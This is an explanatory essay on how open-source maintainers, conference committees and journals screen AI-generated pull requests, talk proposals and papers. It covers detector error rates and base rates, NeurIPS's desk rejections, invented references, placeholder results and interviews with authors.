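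Restricting pull requests to collaborators on GitHub could add to the risk, because only people with write access can then open them. To keep receiving pull requests from a promising outsider, a maintainer has to give that person write access, which lets them change the main version of the code unless other settings protect it. The bypass list for limits avoids this because it doesn't give people write access.

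Chiang cites Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, as an example of confusing the two problems. When it announced its shutdown, Jazzband linked its open membership to whether it could operate safely. But its case was unusual because members could change the code of its packages, which made letting anyone join a real danger. A stranger's pull request changes nothing until a maintainer merges it.

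Reducing slop might still improve security indirectly, because maintainers with fewer bad pull requests to read have more time to examine the ones they merge, including those from people they know. When the attacker offered to help with xz, its only maintainer was an overstretched volunteer under pressure to accept. But a project that keeps strangers out for years may also end up with one tired maintainer.

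Chiang would rather expand review capacity by asking outsiders to share the work and crediting them for it. A stranger's opinion that a patch is safe is worth little, since an attacker could say the same. A test that reproduces a bug is more useful, because a maintainer can read it, run it and see it fail without trusting the person who sent it.

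## How do technical conferences screen AI-written talk proposals?

A programme committee can't check a talk proposal the way a maintainer can run a stranger's test and see it fail, because the talk usually doesn't exist yet. Reviewers get a title, an abstract of a paragraph or two and often an outline, and from these they have to judge whether somebody they may never have met can teach an audience something in half an hour.

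Generated text is harder to catch in proposal review than in code review. A careful reviewer can tell from the code if a generated patch fails to compile, breaks a test or fixes a fault that doesn't exist. But a generated abstract can be accurate and well organised even if its sender knows little about the subject, and the committee then discovers its mistake only during the talk, months later. Maintainers can also question a contributor, while committees usually decide without talking to the applicant.

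Accepting a bad submission does less lasting harm to a conference than to an open-source project, because a bad talk takes 30 minutes but a project may have to maintain bad code for years. Proposals also compete for a fixed number of places, so reviewers can reject a bland one in favor of better ones without having to prove that AI wrote it.

### A few minutes for each proposal

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that oversees Kubernetes, runs large conferences called KubeCon. CNCF's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 2,478 proposals for the March event in Amsterdam, which had 234 breakout sessions, fewer than one for every ten proposals.

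Under CNCF's *Submission Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) for its North American event, each committee member reviews 75 to 125 proposals in up to eight hours, which leaves about four to six minutes for each, including a compulsory written comment. Specialists in each subject then review the highest-scoring 30% again. EuroSciPy, a conference on Python in science, tells volunteers to expect 5 to 15 minutes per proposal. At least three people rate each one, so each proposal takes at least 15 to 45 minutes of volunteer time.

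A reviewer with five minutes per proposal can't check whether the speaker has done what the abstract describes. Reviewers mostly judge the writing, and language models write fluently.

### What reviewers noticed

Steven Lott, who reviews proposals and blogs as slott56, wrote the complaint about outlines that promise "3-4 examples". He suspects that the senders all use the same model, because their proposals differ only in small changes of wording. In a second post, he describes outlines that contain the model's instructions to the speaker, such as "Start with humorous anecdote", without the anecdote itself. Other outlines are walls of keywords, or list objectives and outcomes under every bullet point. The committee then has to work out what the talk would contain, which he finds insulting.

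Many proposals to PyCon AU in 2026 were openly written with AI. The organisers believe many more speakers used it and then edited the result. They accept AI as a way to brainstorm or get past writer's block, but their director quoted a reviewer who was annoyed that one sender hadn't bothered to "mask the fact" that AI wrote the proposal. The reviewer was complaining about a lack of effort, but taking the remark literally would favour people who hide their use of AI over those who admit it.

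GÉANT's *The year TNC went robot* reports the same uniformity at TNC, a conference for people who run research and education networks. The committee saw nearly identical titles and the same bulleted lists with highlighted sections, which put reviewers off and made submissions hard to tell apart. The programme coordinator sympathises with the submitters, because the patterns show only when proposals are compared, and someone who has asked a model for one abstract can easily think the result is distinctive.

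All of this evidence is testimony from organisers, none of whom published a count. They could describe only the generated proposals they recognised, and reviewers probably took any convincing ones for good proposals.

In a CNCF blog post, Whitney, a frequent speaker who has reviewed hundreds of proposals, describes giving ChatGPT a one-line prompt for a KubeCon abstract about a Kubernetes feature that enforces rules on what people deploy. The result met all four of her criteria for a good proposal: a clear idea, some detail, a defined audience and stated takeaways. So she added two more, that the text shouldn't obviously come from AI and that it should show some human personality.

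The signs of AI writing she lists include heavy use of em dashes, paired adjectives, lists of three and the phrase "In this talk, we'll". She also published prompts that tell a model to avoid most of them, which anyone can use to get past reviewers who rely on the list. The abstract she produced this way still contains an em dash and a pair of adjectives.

It is still a much better proposal. The model asked about her work before writing anything, and the new abstract compares two tools she was trying out on a platform she was building. The model wrote every sentence, but the talk is based on her own experience. A rule against generated text would reject this proposal even though it isn't slop.

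### Record numbers without a clear flood

PyCon US, the largest Python conference, received a little over 700 proposals in 2023 and 990 in 2024 (PyCon US, 2024). The number fell to 938 in 2025 (PyCon US, 2025), then reached 1,015 for the latest conference. The committee accepted 13% of those and called many of the rest strong (PyCon US, 2026). The jump of almost 40% in 2024 came in the first full conference cycle after ChatGPT's release, but the organisers don't attribute it to AI, and the total has grown by less than 3% since.

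Some smaller events, including PyCon AU, also received a record number of proposals in 2026. *Reviewing a Record Number of Submissions for RSECon26* (Migenda, 2026) reports 215 proposals for a British conference of research software engineers. These records show that more people want to speak, but not how many of them checked their proposals.

Migenda reports that most reviewers recommended accepting over 100 of the 117 talks and live demonstrations, and that the median score was 16 out of 19. The conference had room for fewer than half. Migenda takes the scores as a sign of very high quality, and he may be right. But the scores would be the same if AI had polished everybody's abstracts to a similar standard, so that reviewers could no longer use the writing to tell a good talk from an ordinary one.

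The number of talk proposals may have grown slowly because accepted speakers have to prepare the talk, travel and answer questions, and PyCon US 2026 was entirely in person. This work makes acceptance worth less to somebody who has nothing to say, but it deters only people who think ahead, since a speaker can still withdraw after being chosen.

### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers can also submit AI slop. In 2026, RSECon had its first case of a reviewer submitting reviews that a model had very obviously written without supervision. The comments were often patronising and gave misleading or nonsensical advice, so the organisers discarded them. They plan to write an AI policy for both speakers and reviewers.

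Some people volunteer as reviewers to improve their CVs, as others do by submitting pull requests. In 2025, an "immigration influencer" encouraged his followers to sign up as reviewers at RSECon and other conferences, saying that it would help them apply for a US green card. RSECon now asks volunteers how they have been involved in its community. Volunteers could use a model to write their answers, but these are easier to check than an abstract because they describe past involvement.

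In a small test at GÉANT, the coordinator gave Microsoft's Copilot the titles of the 120 short talks submitted and a list of talks already accepted, and asked for a balanced selection of 32. Copilot chose only 30, 24 of them about AI, and the committee judged the selection not at all representative of the submissions. This was a single attempt using only titles, so it is weak evidence about what a current model could do with full proposals and better instructions.

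### Allow, disclose or forbid

KubeCon discourages poor AI work without banning AI. CNCF's current *Call For Proposals (CFP)*, for Barcelona in March 2027, says that AI can help non-native English speakers but strongly discourages proposals that seem low-quality or "clearly AI-generated 'slop.'" People who keep submitting slop may lose their place in the review process or the right to submit to future CNCF events. The wording hasn't changed since the call for CNCF's Amsterdam event. The *Submission Guideline* for KCD Kuala Lumpur, a local community event, copies most of that wording but leaves out the threat of a ban.

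A ban should work better at conferences than on GitHub. A banned contributor can open another account, but a speaker has to appear on stage and usually wants credit under their own name. For the same reason, someone banned by mistake may be turned away from other events too.

Other conferences ban AI-written proposals. PyCon US's *Proposal Guidelines* (2025) reject proposals written "solely or to a large extent" by a language model, with no second chance to submit. PyCon Ireland's *Call for Speakers* (2026) refuses those that a model wrote entirely or substantially. Neither document explains how reviewers should identify such proposals.

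EuroPython's *Call for Proposals* allows people to improve an abstract with an AI model if they say so in the notes, and warns that generated proposals without a note might score badly. The University of Waterloo's *UWTL Protocols Regarding the Use of Generative AI in Proposal Submission*, written for a teaching conference, is stricter. It lets presenters use AI to find ideas or proofread but not to create the abstract, and requires them to disclose any use, including the prompt. Reviewers may not use AI to evaluate proposals.

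PyData Amsterdam's *Call for Proposals (CfP)* focuses on what the proposal claims. Speakers may use AI to translate their text or improve its grammar and structure. They shouldn't invent results or case studies, claim experience they lack, send near-identical proposals in bulk, or submit an AI-generated proposal for a talk they couldn't confidently deliver.

| Conference | AI in proposals | Limit per person | Speakers' names |
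|---|---|---|---|
| CNCF's KubeCon | Allowed, but slop discouraged | 3 | Visible to reviewers |
| PyCon US | Largely generated text forbidden | 3 | Hidden in the first round |
| EuroPython | Allowed if disclosed | 3 talks or tutorials, 2 posters | Hidden in the public vote |
| PyData Amsterdam | Translation and editing allowed | 2 | Hidden |
| PyCon AU | Tolerated for ideas and drafting | None in 2026 | Hidden in the first round |

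None of these conferences has published how many proposals it rejected or people it banned under its AI rule. PyCon US had the same prohibition for its 2025 conference and received more proposals the following year, but nobody knows how many it would have received without the rule.

Limits on the number of proposals are easier to enforce because software can count them. PyCon US and EuroPython disregard every proposal from a person who exceeds the limit, and co-speaker proposals count toward it. The Amsterdam call included a warning that anyone who exceeded its limit of three would have all their proposals removed, including those shared with other speakers. The Barcelona call keeps the limit but omits the warning.

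Limiting proposals per speaker, like limiting pull requests per contributor, does little when many people send one each. A limit of three may even encourage some speakers to submit three, now that the second and third take minutes to write. PyCon AU set no limit and found that several similar proposals from one speaker tended to look more average, so sending more may be a poor strategy anyway.

### Asking for something harder to generate

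KubeCon reviewers already score each proposal for originality, and GÉANT's AI coordinator, Daniela Brauner, recommends that TNC do the same. Reviewers then don't have to decide whether a model or a person wrote the text, because a generic proposal scores badly either way. This works best on the near-identical proposals that the TNC committee saw. However, good introductory talks are rarely original, and a conference that wants beginners to attend needs some of them. Brauner also suggests asking which existing problem in the community the talk addresses, but a model can answer that in seconds.

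Asking for first-hand experience is a better test when speakers must also provide something reviewers can check. AI Security Summit's *Call for Speakers* (2026) required every talk to include original work, such as a live demonstration, a new tool, research findings or an account of a technical failure. Its organisers wanted to exclude any talk that could come from somebody "who read the blog post instead of doing the work". SkiSides' *Call for Proposals*, for a small security conference in January 2027, asks for supporting evidence or links to a demonstration, and for what has changed since any earlier presentation.

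Asking for specifics without evidence is a weak screen, because a model can invent a convincing story about a database failure as easily as it can write a general introduction. A working demonstration shows that the thing described in the abstract exists, but it is weaker proof of skill than it used to be because a coding agent can build one. Requiring a demonstration suits security and engineering talks better than talks about running a community or teaching children, where there may be nothing to demonstrate.

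KubeCon also asks for a recording of an earlier talk. First-time speakers can instead send a video of themselves talking for a few minutes. A recording shows whether somebody can present, but not whether they know the subject of the new proposal. Reviewers with five minutes per proposal are unlikely to watch much of it.

Rupert Holland, a technical author at GÉANT, suggests asking speakers for a 30- to 60-second video informally summarising their proposal. At one minute per video, one person would need two hours to watch those for TNC's 120 short talks and 41 hours for all 2,478 Amsterdam proposals, or about 12 hours for only the top-scoring 30%. Speakers can still read out a generated script, and the video reveals their accent, face and often their age. It also favours people who are confident on camera, who aren't always those with the most to teach.

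A conversation tests understanding more directly, as when reviewers' questions exposed some Zig contributors' lack of understanding. KubeCon, PyCon US and EuroPython don't require one, presumably because of the time. A ten-minute call about each of PyCon US's 1,015 proposals would take 169 hours. Calling only twice as many people as the committee could accept would take about 44 hours. No conference covered here has published a trial of such calls. The calls would also need care, because a nervous first-time speaker can do badly in an interview about a subject they know well.

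Organisers could also invite speakers instead of taking proposals. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) suggested this for research conferences after hearing that ICLR had received 60,000 papers for 2027. He argues that it would also let organisers include more women and researchers from low-income countries. Organisers would have to look for these speakers, because they tend to invite people they have already heard of and learn about others through open calls. Invitations therefore seem most useful for part of a programme, with an open call for the rest.

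### Help with English

The best argument against banning AI in proposals is that the committee is choosing a talk, not prose. A reviewer with five minutes may pass over an engineer who has run a difficult system for ten years but writes English slowly, and prefer a smoother abstract from somebody with far less to say. Help from a model removes that disadvantage. GÉANT's programme coordinator acknowledges her privilege as a native speaker, and the CNCF says it allows AI to help non-native speakers.

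Her two colleagues disagree about how speakers should use AI. Brauner recommends that speakers start from their own ideas and use a model to structure the text and correct the language. Holland recommends letting the model produce a rough outline and then writing the text personally, because a final polish by a model replaces the writer's voice with the most predictable wording. His advice suits people who write English easily, but others need the most help at the end, when the text has to be correct.

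Read strictly, PyCon US's rule against text written "to a large extent" by a model covers a proposal that its author wrote in Polish and had a model translate. The conference invites proposals for a track of talks in Spanish but has no equivalent for other languages. PyData Amsterdam handles this better by allowing translation and forbidding invented experience, which is what would harm an audience.

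Even a permissive rule can fail if reviewers mark people down for writing that sounds like AI. AI-detection software produces many false positives, as GÉANT points out, and a reviewer who looks for em dashes is doing much the same thing by eye. EuroPython's note helps somewhat, because reviewers learn from it why a text sounds as it does before they judge it. It would help more if organisers promised that the note couldn't lower the score. It is not known how many good speakers have lost a place because their translated prose sounded like AI.

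### Hidden names against track records

Many community conferences hide speakers' names so that reviewers can't favour people they know, which most helps unknown speakers with good ideas. PyCon US's *Proposing a Talk* warns past speakers that nobody will see who they are in the first round. In the public vote described in EuroPython's *Community Voting* (2026), voters saw 616 proposals without names, in a random order that differed for each voter. PyData Amsterdam's reviewers see no names or employers, and speakers may not mention projects that would identify them.

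AI slop gives committees a reason to consider who the speaker is, because that is the quickest way to tell whether somebody has really run the system described in the abstract. KubeCon's reviewers see names and score each speaker's expertise. Their software can also list a speaker's other proposals and find similar ones, which helps expose bulk submissions. But checking for past talks and impressive employers also screens out students, career changers and engineers who have never spoken in public.

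The conflict between anonymous review and checking speakers' claims is clearest in PyData Amsterdam's rules. Speakers may not claim experience they lack, but reviewers can't see anything that would let them check. Asking for evidence works well elsewhere, but it would also break anonymity here, because a link to a demonstration usually leads to its author's account.

PyCon AU reviews proposals in two rounds, the first without names and the second with them, which is a good compromise. In the second round, reviewers judge whether the speaker suits the talk rather than grade the biography. Junior engineers are welcome to describe what they have learned and needn't pretend to be more senior. A conference could add a separate field for recordings and demonstrations that reviewers open only in the second round.

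How reviewers use a speaker's name matters as much as when they see it. They should use it to check the claims in the proposal. A speaker who claims to run four thousand servers should have some trace of that job, while one who says they learned Python last year needs no such evidence. This puts the burden of proof on people who claim a lot, including those who used a model to write their claims, and not on honest beginners.

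First-round reviewers still have to read generated proposals without knowing who sent them. They may also pass over some good newcomers once they see the names. PyCon AU keeps a snapshot of its reviewers' scores to look for bias, so it could measure this by comparing first-time speakers' scores in the two rounds and publishing the change.

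## How are machine-written papers and invented references detected?

Journals and research conferences have more to check than a talk committee because they receive a full text and a list of sources. Editors can run the text through an AI-text detector, look up the references, search for leftovers from a draft or question the authors. A detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, and looking up references shows whether the sources exist, but neither shows whether the research is sound.

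### How a detector reaches a score

Pangram and GPTZero, two widely used commercial detectors, are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort things into categories. Their developers train them on large amounts of text by people and by language models to recognize the patterns of wording typical of each. The company Pangram compares the result to a map on which writers with similar styles lie close together, so that human and AI text form separate clusters. The detectors judge style, as a reviewer who looks for em dashes does, but from far more examples. They don't look for a hidden mark or search a record of what chatbots have written.

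Pangram, which the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS used this year, cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text (NeurIPS, 2026). It counts a window as AI-generated if that probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows counted this way. A score of 80% therefore means that Pangram flagged four out of five windows, not that there is an 80% chance that AI wrote the paper or that AI wrote 80% of the words.

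GPTZero classifies documents as human, AI or mixed, and also scores each sentence. Its developers, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), explain in *GPTZero* that the mixed category removes an ambiguity in simpler detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that AI wrote half the text or that the prediction for the whole text is uncertain. GPTZero's AI category includes text that a person wrote and a model then polished, so an editor whose rules allow polishing has to look at the finer labels within that category, which are less reliable than the three main ones.

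### How often detectors are wrong

The cleanest test uses text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because almost any flag on it must be a false positive. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues ran both detectors on 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and neither flagged any. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both on 200 human and 200 AI texts and found no mistakes.

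These samples are too small to confirm very low error rates. At the usual 95% confidence level, a detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts without an error.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a larger audit of four detectors, three of them commercial, by researchers at the University of Chicago. They proposed that an institution first decide how much human writing it can tolerate being wrongly flagged, for instance 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that limit. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, only Pangram met strict standards on the main measures for text from all four AI models tested.

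GPTZero later ran a newer version of its own detector on the Chicago data. It reports that its detector and Pangram each wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human texts (0.05%), and that GPTZero caught 99.3% of the AI texts and Pangram 98.9%. With one error in 1,992, the true false positive rate could still be almost 0.3%, and the texts were reviews, blogs, news and novels rather than research papers. Adam and colleagues, GPTZero's developers, put Pangram's catch rate below 90% in their own paper, which used different texts. The share of AI text that a detector catches evidently depends a good deal on who assembles the test.

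A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose a lot when "mixed" counted.

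The two detectors also often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human, even though the researchers counted its "mixed" verdicts as AI. At least one of the detectors was wrong about each of those 108 articles, but nobody knows which.

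Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. So a detector can catch most generated text and still not distinguish it from a person's own text that a model has edited. The rewriting went further than correcting grammar because the prompt asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human.

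Karr and colleagues then ran all the versions through Undetectable AI, a humanizer that rewrites text to evade detectors. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the resulting AI text. Adam and colleagues train GPTZero on the output of such services and describe it as more robust than its rivals, but that training didn't help against this one. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts were still accurate. Even so, someone who openly has a model tidy their prose is currently much more likely to be flagged than someone who generates a paper and pays to disguise it.

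Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts that the researchers had not altered, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues tell institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences, partly because texts with long and academic words tend to get higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which presumably also had many long words. The main reason for the difference is probably that theologians use AI more.

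### Why the share of machine-written papers matters

The probability that a flagged paper is machine-written depends on both the detector's error rate and the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are machine-written. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, discusses the difference between a detector's overall accuracy and the reliability of its verdict on a single text, after a critic accused the winner of a short-story prize of using a language model.

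Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 10% are machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those. It correctly flags 900 papers. Of the 9,000 human-written papers, it wrongly flags 18 if its false-positive rate is 0.2% and 180 if the rate is 2%. The table also shows the case where only 1% of papers are machine-written.

| Machine-written papers | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
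|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.2% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 2% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.2% | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 100 (1%) | 2% | 90 | 198 | 69% |

With the 2% false-positive rate, more than half of flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 2.2% of the papers are machine-written. A flag from the same detector can therefore be reasonable evidence at a venue with many generated submissions and poor evidence at one with few.

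The calculation treats honest authors as one group, but many use AI in ways the rules allow. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 honest authors had a model rewrite their prose, and the detector flags 64% of those papers, as Pangram did with the older abstracts. That adds 640 wrong flags. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the other honest authors' papers, about 42% of all flags would fall on authors who had followed the rules.

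Humanizers also make a detector's flags less reliable. If every machine-written paper went through a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would correctly flag 40 papers and still wrongly flag 18 honest ones, so almost a third of its flags would be wrong.

### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similarly peripheral changes, and state how they had used it. The chairs then ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the submissions and found that 273 of 969 (28.2%) scored 100%.

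The researchers were surprised by the result and compared it with other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. FAccT papers resemble position papers, and those from 2022 predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Number | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
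| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The chairs worried that a few sentences could make a whole 300-word window count as AI-generated, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. However, Pangram also missed more AI-written papers with the shorter windows. Ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write all scored 100% with the long windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones.

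On 2 June 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%), normally without appeal, for one of these reasons:

- Seventy-seven papers scored at least 90%.
- Seventy-nine scored at least 80%, and either an author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above that score, or an author had another desk rejection.
- Twenty-two scored at least 50%, and their authors had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing.

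Another 123 papers (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90% without these aggravating factors. Their authors had until 15 June to prove they had followed the rule by supplying both a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits and an analysis showing that the edits added nothing of substance. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many succeeded, so the final number of rejections is between 178 and 301.

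False positives on purely human prose can't explain most of Pangram's flags among the 969 submissions. Pangram flagged none of 159 FAccT papers from 2022, so its true false-positive rate could be at most about 1.9%. Even that rate would produce only about 18 wrong flags.

It is less certain that Pangram separated permitted editing from forbidden writing. The chairs tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter ten 100-word passages in a dozen ways, from proofreading to writing new text. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden changes and none of the permitted edits. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. But with only ten passages, a flag rate as high as one in four could have gone unnoticed. Pangram flagged most of Karr and colleagues' rewrites, which resemble what the chairs call heavy copy-editing. The chairs class that, along with translation, as only borderline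 permissible.

One rejected researcher called the detector uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's chairs, which scored between 24% and 69%, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The researcher didn't claim that the chairs had used AI. The comparison is partly persuasive, because a paper with a score of 69% would have been rejected if its authors had declared no AI use. But none of these papers reached the 80% needed for rejection on the other grounds, so the test doesn't discredit most of the rejections.

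The 22 rejections based on declarations are the hardest to defend. The chairs treated a score of 50% or more as a sign of dishonesty if the authors had declared that they used no AI. If the score was a false positive, the author lost the right to appeal for making a true statement. Someone with a higher score who admitted using AI could get a chance to show their drafts.

Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, considers it bad practice to reject a paper as machine-written on a detector's output alone, and says that a person checks every such case where he handles them. By that standard, NeurIPS should have given authors the chance to produce drafts for the 77 papers it rejected on score alone, as it did for the 123.

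The chairs argue that somebody has to bear the burden of uncertainty. They accept that an author could check every line of AI text and use it only to rephrase their own ideas. But a reader can't tell such a paper from one that nobody checked, and with so many suspect submissions the chairs didn't think they could rely on authors' word. They argue that authors who use AI heavily should keep records, because authors can document their work more easily than reviewers can reconstruct it. This is a fair argument for asking for records in future, but a weaker one for 2026, because the call's AI rules did not tell authors to keep a version history, and someone who wrote in a program that doesn't save one had nothing to show.

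### Checking whether references exist

A reference is easier to check than a writing style, because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. Language models sometimes invent references that look right, with real researchers' names and a plausible journal. Software can look for invented references by extracting a paper's reference list, splitting it into entries and searching databases for each title. A person then checks the entries that the software couldn't match.

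In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked references in all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. The papers contained about 740,000 references. To keep the work manageable, the researchers checked only those that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn each cited title into a title in the databases, then divided by the length of the longer title. A reference passed if the result was no more than a tenth, so a 50-character title could contain five wrong characters and still pass.

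The software found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found at least one invented reference in only 295 of the papers. The other 90% were false alarms, mostly because the software had misread the PDF or matched titles too crudely. Only 5% of papers with one unmatched reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

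The count of 295 papers is a minimum, because the researchers skipped most kinds of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Twenty of the papers were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half were from EMNLP 2025.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. Their software accepts only exact matches, which leaves five to ten references per paper for a person to check. They found no invented references in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread across 13 papers. Some of the 38 had a reworded title but otherwise pointed to a real paper. In one paper, more than half the references either had reworded titles or could not be traced.

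Invented references also got past reviewers at NeurIPS 2025, where each paper had three to five of them. GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 probably invented references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026) classified these references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. Sixty-six were entirely made up, 27 mixed real and false details, and two still contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname". Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, so checking only that the link worked would not have exposed them.

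| Papers | Checked | With an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |
| Four computing conferences, 2025 | 353 | 13 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted different things and Sakai's group checked only some references. Still, they all suggest a rate of at most a few papers in a hundred. In medicine the rate is lower but has risen just as steeply. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites a Columbia University study of the biomedical archive PubMed Central, in which the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026.

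### What a false reference proves

An invented reference doesn't show that AI wrote the paper. Authors often copy references from Google Scholar, reference-management software or other people's papers, all of which can contain false entries. Ansari traced one invented reference in a NeurIPS paper to an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suspects that a model learned it from that version, but a person could equally have copied it. An author may also write every sentence themselves and ask a chatbot only to format the reference list.

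AI is the most likely origin of most of the invented references. People also copied references carelessly in 2021, but Bienz and colleagues found no invented references from that year. In a paper whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar, they also found a real reference whose web address ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds to links. All four conferences required authors to declare their use of AI, but nobody in the sample had declared using it for references.

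An invented reference shows that nobody looked up the source before citing it. One bad entry among forty may be a copying mistake, but a paper in which half the sources can't be found suggests that its authors never read the literature they describe. Sakai and colleagues advise against punishing authors for an invented reference alone and would rather give them tools to check their reference lists before submitting. Bienz and colleagues would let conferences treat fake citations as misconduct equal to fabrication. Automatic checking at submission seems the better first step because so many of the software's alarms were false, and an honest author can clear up a false alarm or correct a copied mistake in minutes.

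Even a reference that exists can be worthless. Bienz and colleagues traced one cited title to ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. The paper had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. The same profile has since added 40 similar papers. A program that only checked whether the title appeared online would have accepted the reference.

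Invented references may not remain a useful sign that a paper went unchecked. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a reference outright and couldn't, although it still got authors and identifiers wrong. If models stop inventing references, a paper with genuine references could be just as unchecked as one with false ones.

### Results that authors call placeholders

Some papers contain unfinished content or notes admitting it. In October 2026, Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, which lists 20 such submissions to ICLR 2027 and more than a dozen such papers on arXiv. Shah (2026) found them with an automated search, then checked them by hand and dropped many ambiguous cases.

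One submission describes the results in five tables as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace with real ones. Another says its figures are draft numbers to replace before submission, then notes that the best ones are in bold. The abstract of an arXiv paper reports that its method proved 100% of the problems in one test, but the figure comes from a table captioned "Planning scenario, not measured results".

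The cases on the list vary in seriousness. Several submissions have "TBD" (to be determined) where a result should be, which is unfinished but doesn't mislead anyone. Two papers explain what TBD means, but Shah found no TBDs in them, so their authors may have filled in the results and forgotten to remove the note. Some placeholder captions may have been left in by the same kind of oversight. Shah cautions that his list doesn't establish whether anyone ran the experiments, whether AI was involved or whether the authors meant to mislead.

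A caption like this is still stronger evidence of carelessness than a detector score, because an author who had read the final paper would have removed it. The search doesn't show how common made-up results are, because it can only find people who left the note in, and deleting it takes a second. If ICLR received 60,000 papers, as Hiemstra heard, the 20 cases are about one in 3,000.

### Asking authors about their papers

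Shah is also an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal. Its submissions tripled within a year, and it now desk-rejects about 53% of them, up from about 6% in 2023. During two weeks in August 2026, he picked ten papers he would otherwise have desk-rejected and asked their authors for a conversation. 机器之心 summarises his account.

One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk, and one arranged a meeting but didn't appear. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors. He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, and then more technical ones. Only one paper's author answered everything. For three papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer the basic questions.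 One of these three could not find where the paper supported the main results in its abstract.

Shah rejected all ten papers. One author had answered every question, but that paper contained a serious error, which the author acknowledged. TMLR allowed only that paper to be resubmitted. Two of the authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and Pangram scored both authors' answers as 100% AI.

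These results don't show how many researchers can't explain their papers, because Shah chose the papers informally from those he already thought were poor. He also didn't question anyone who had written a good paper, so it's unknown how often nerves or weak spoken English would make a competent author fail. However, nerves are unlikely to explain why someone doesn't know what their own symbols mean.

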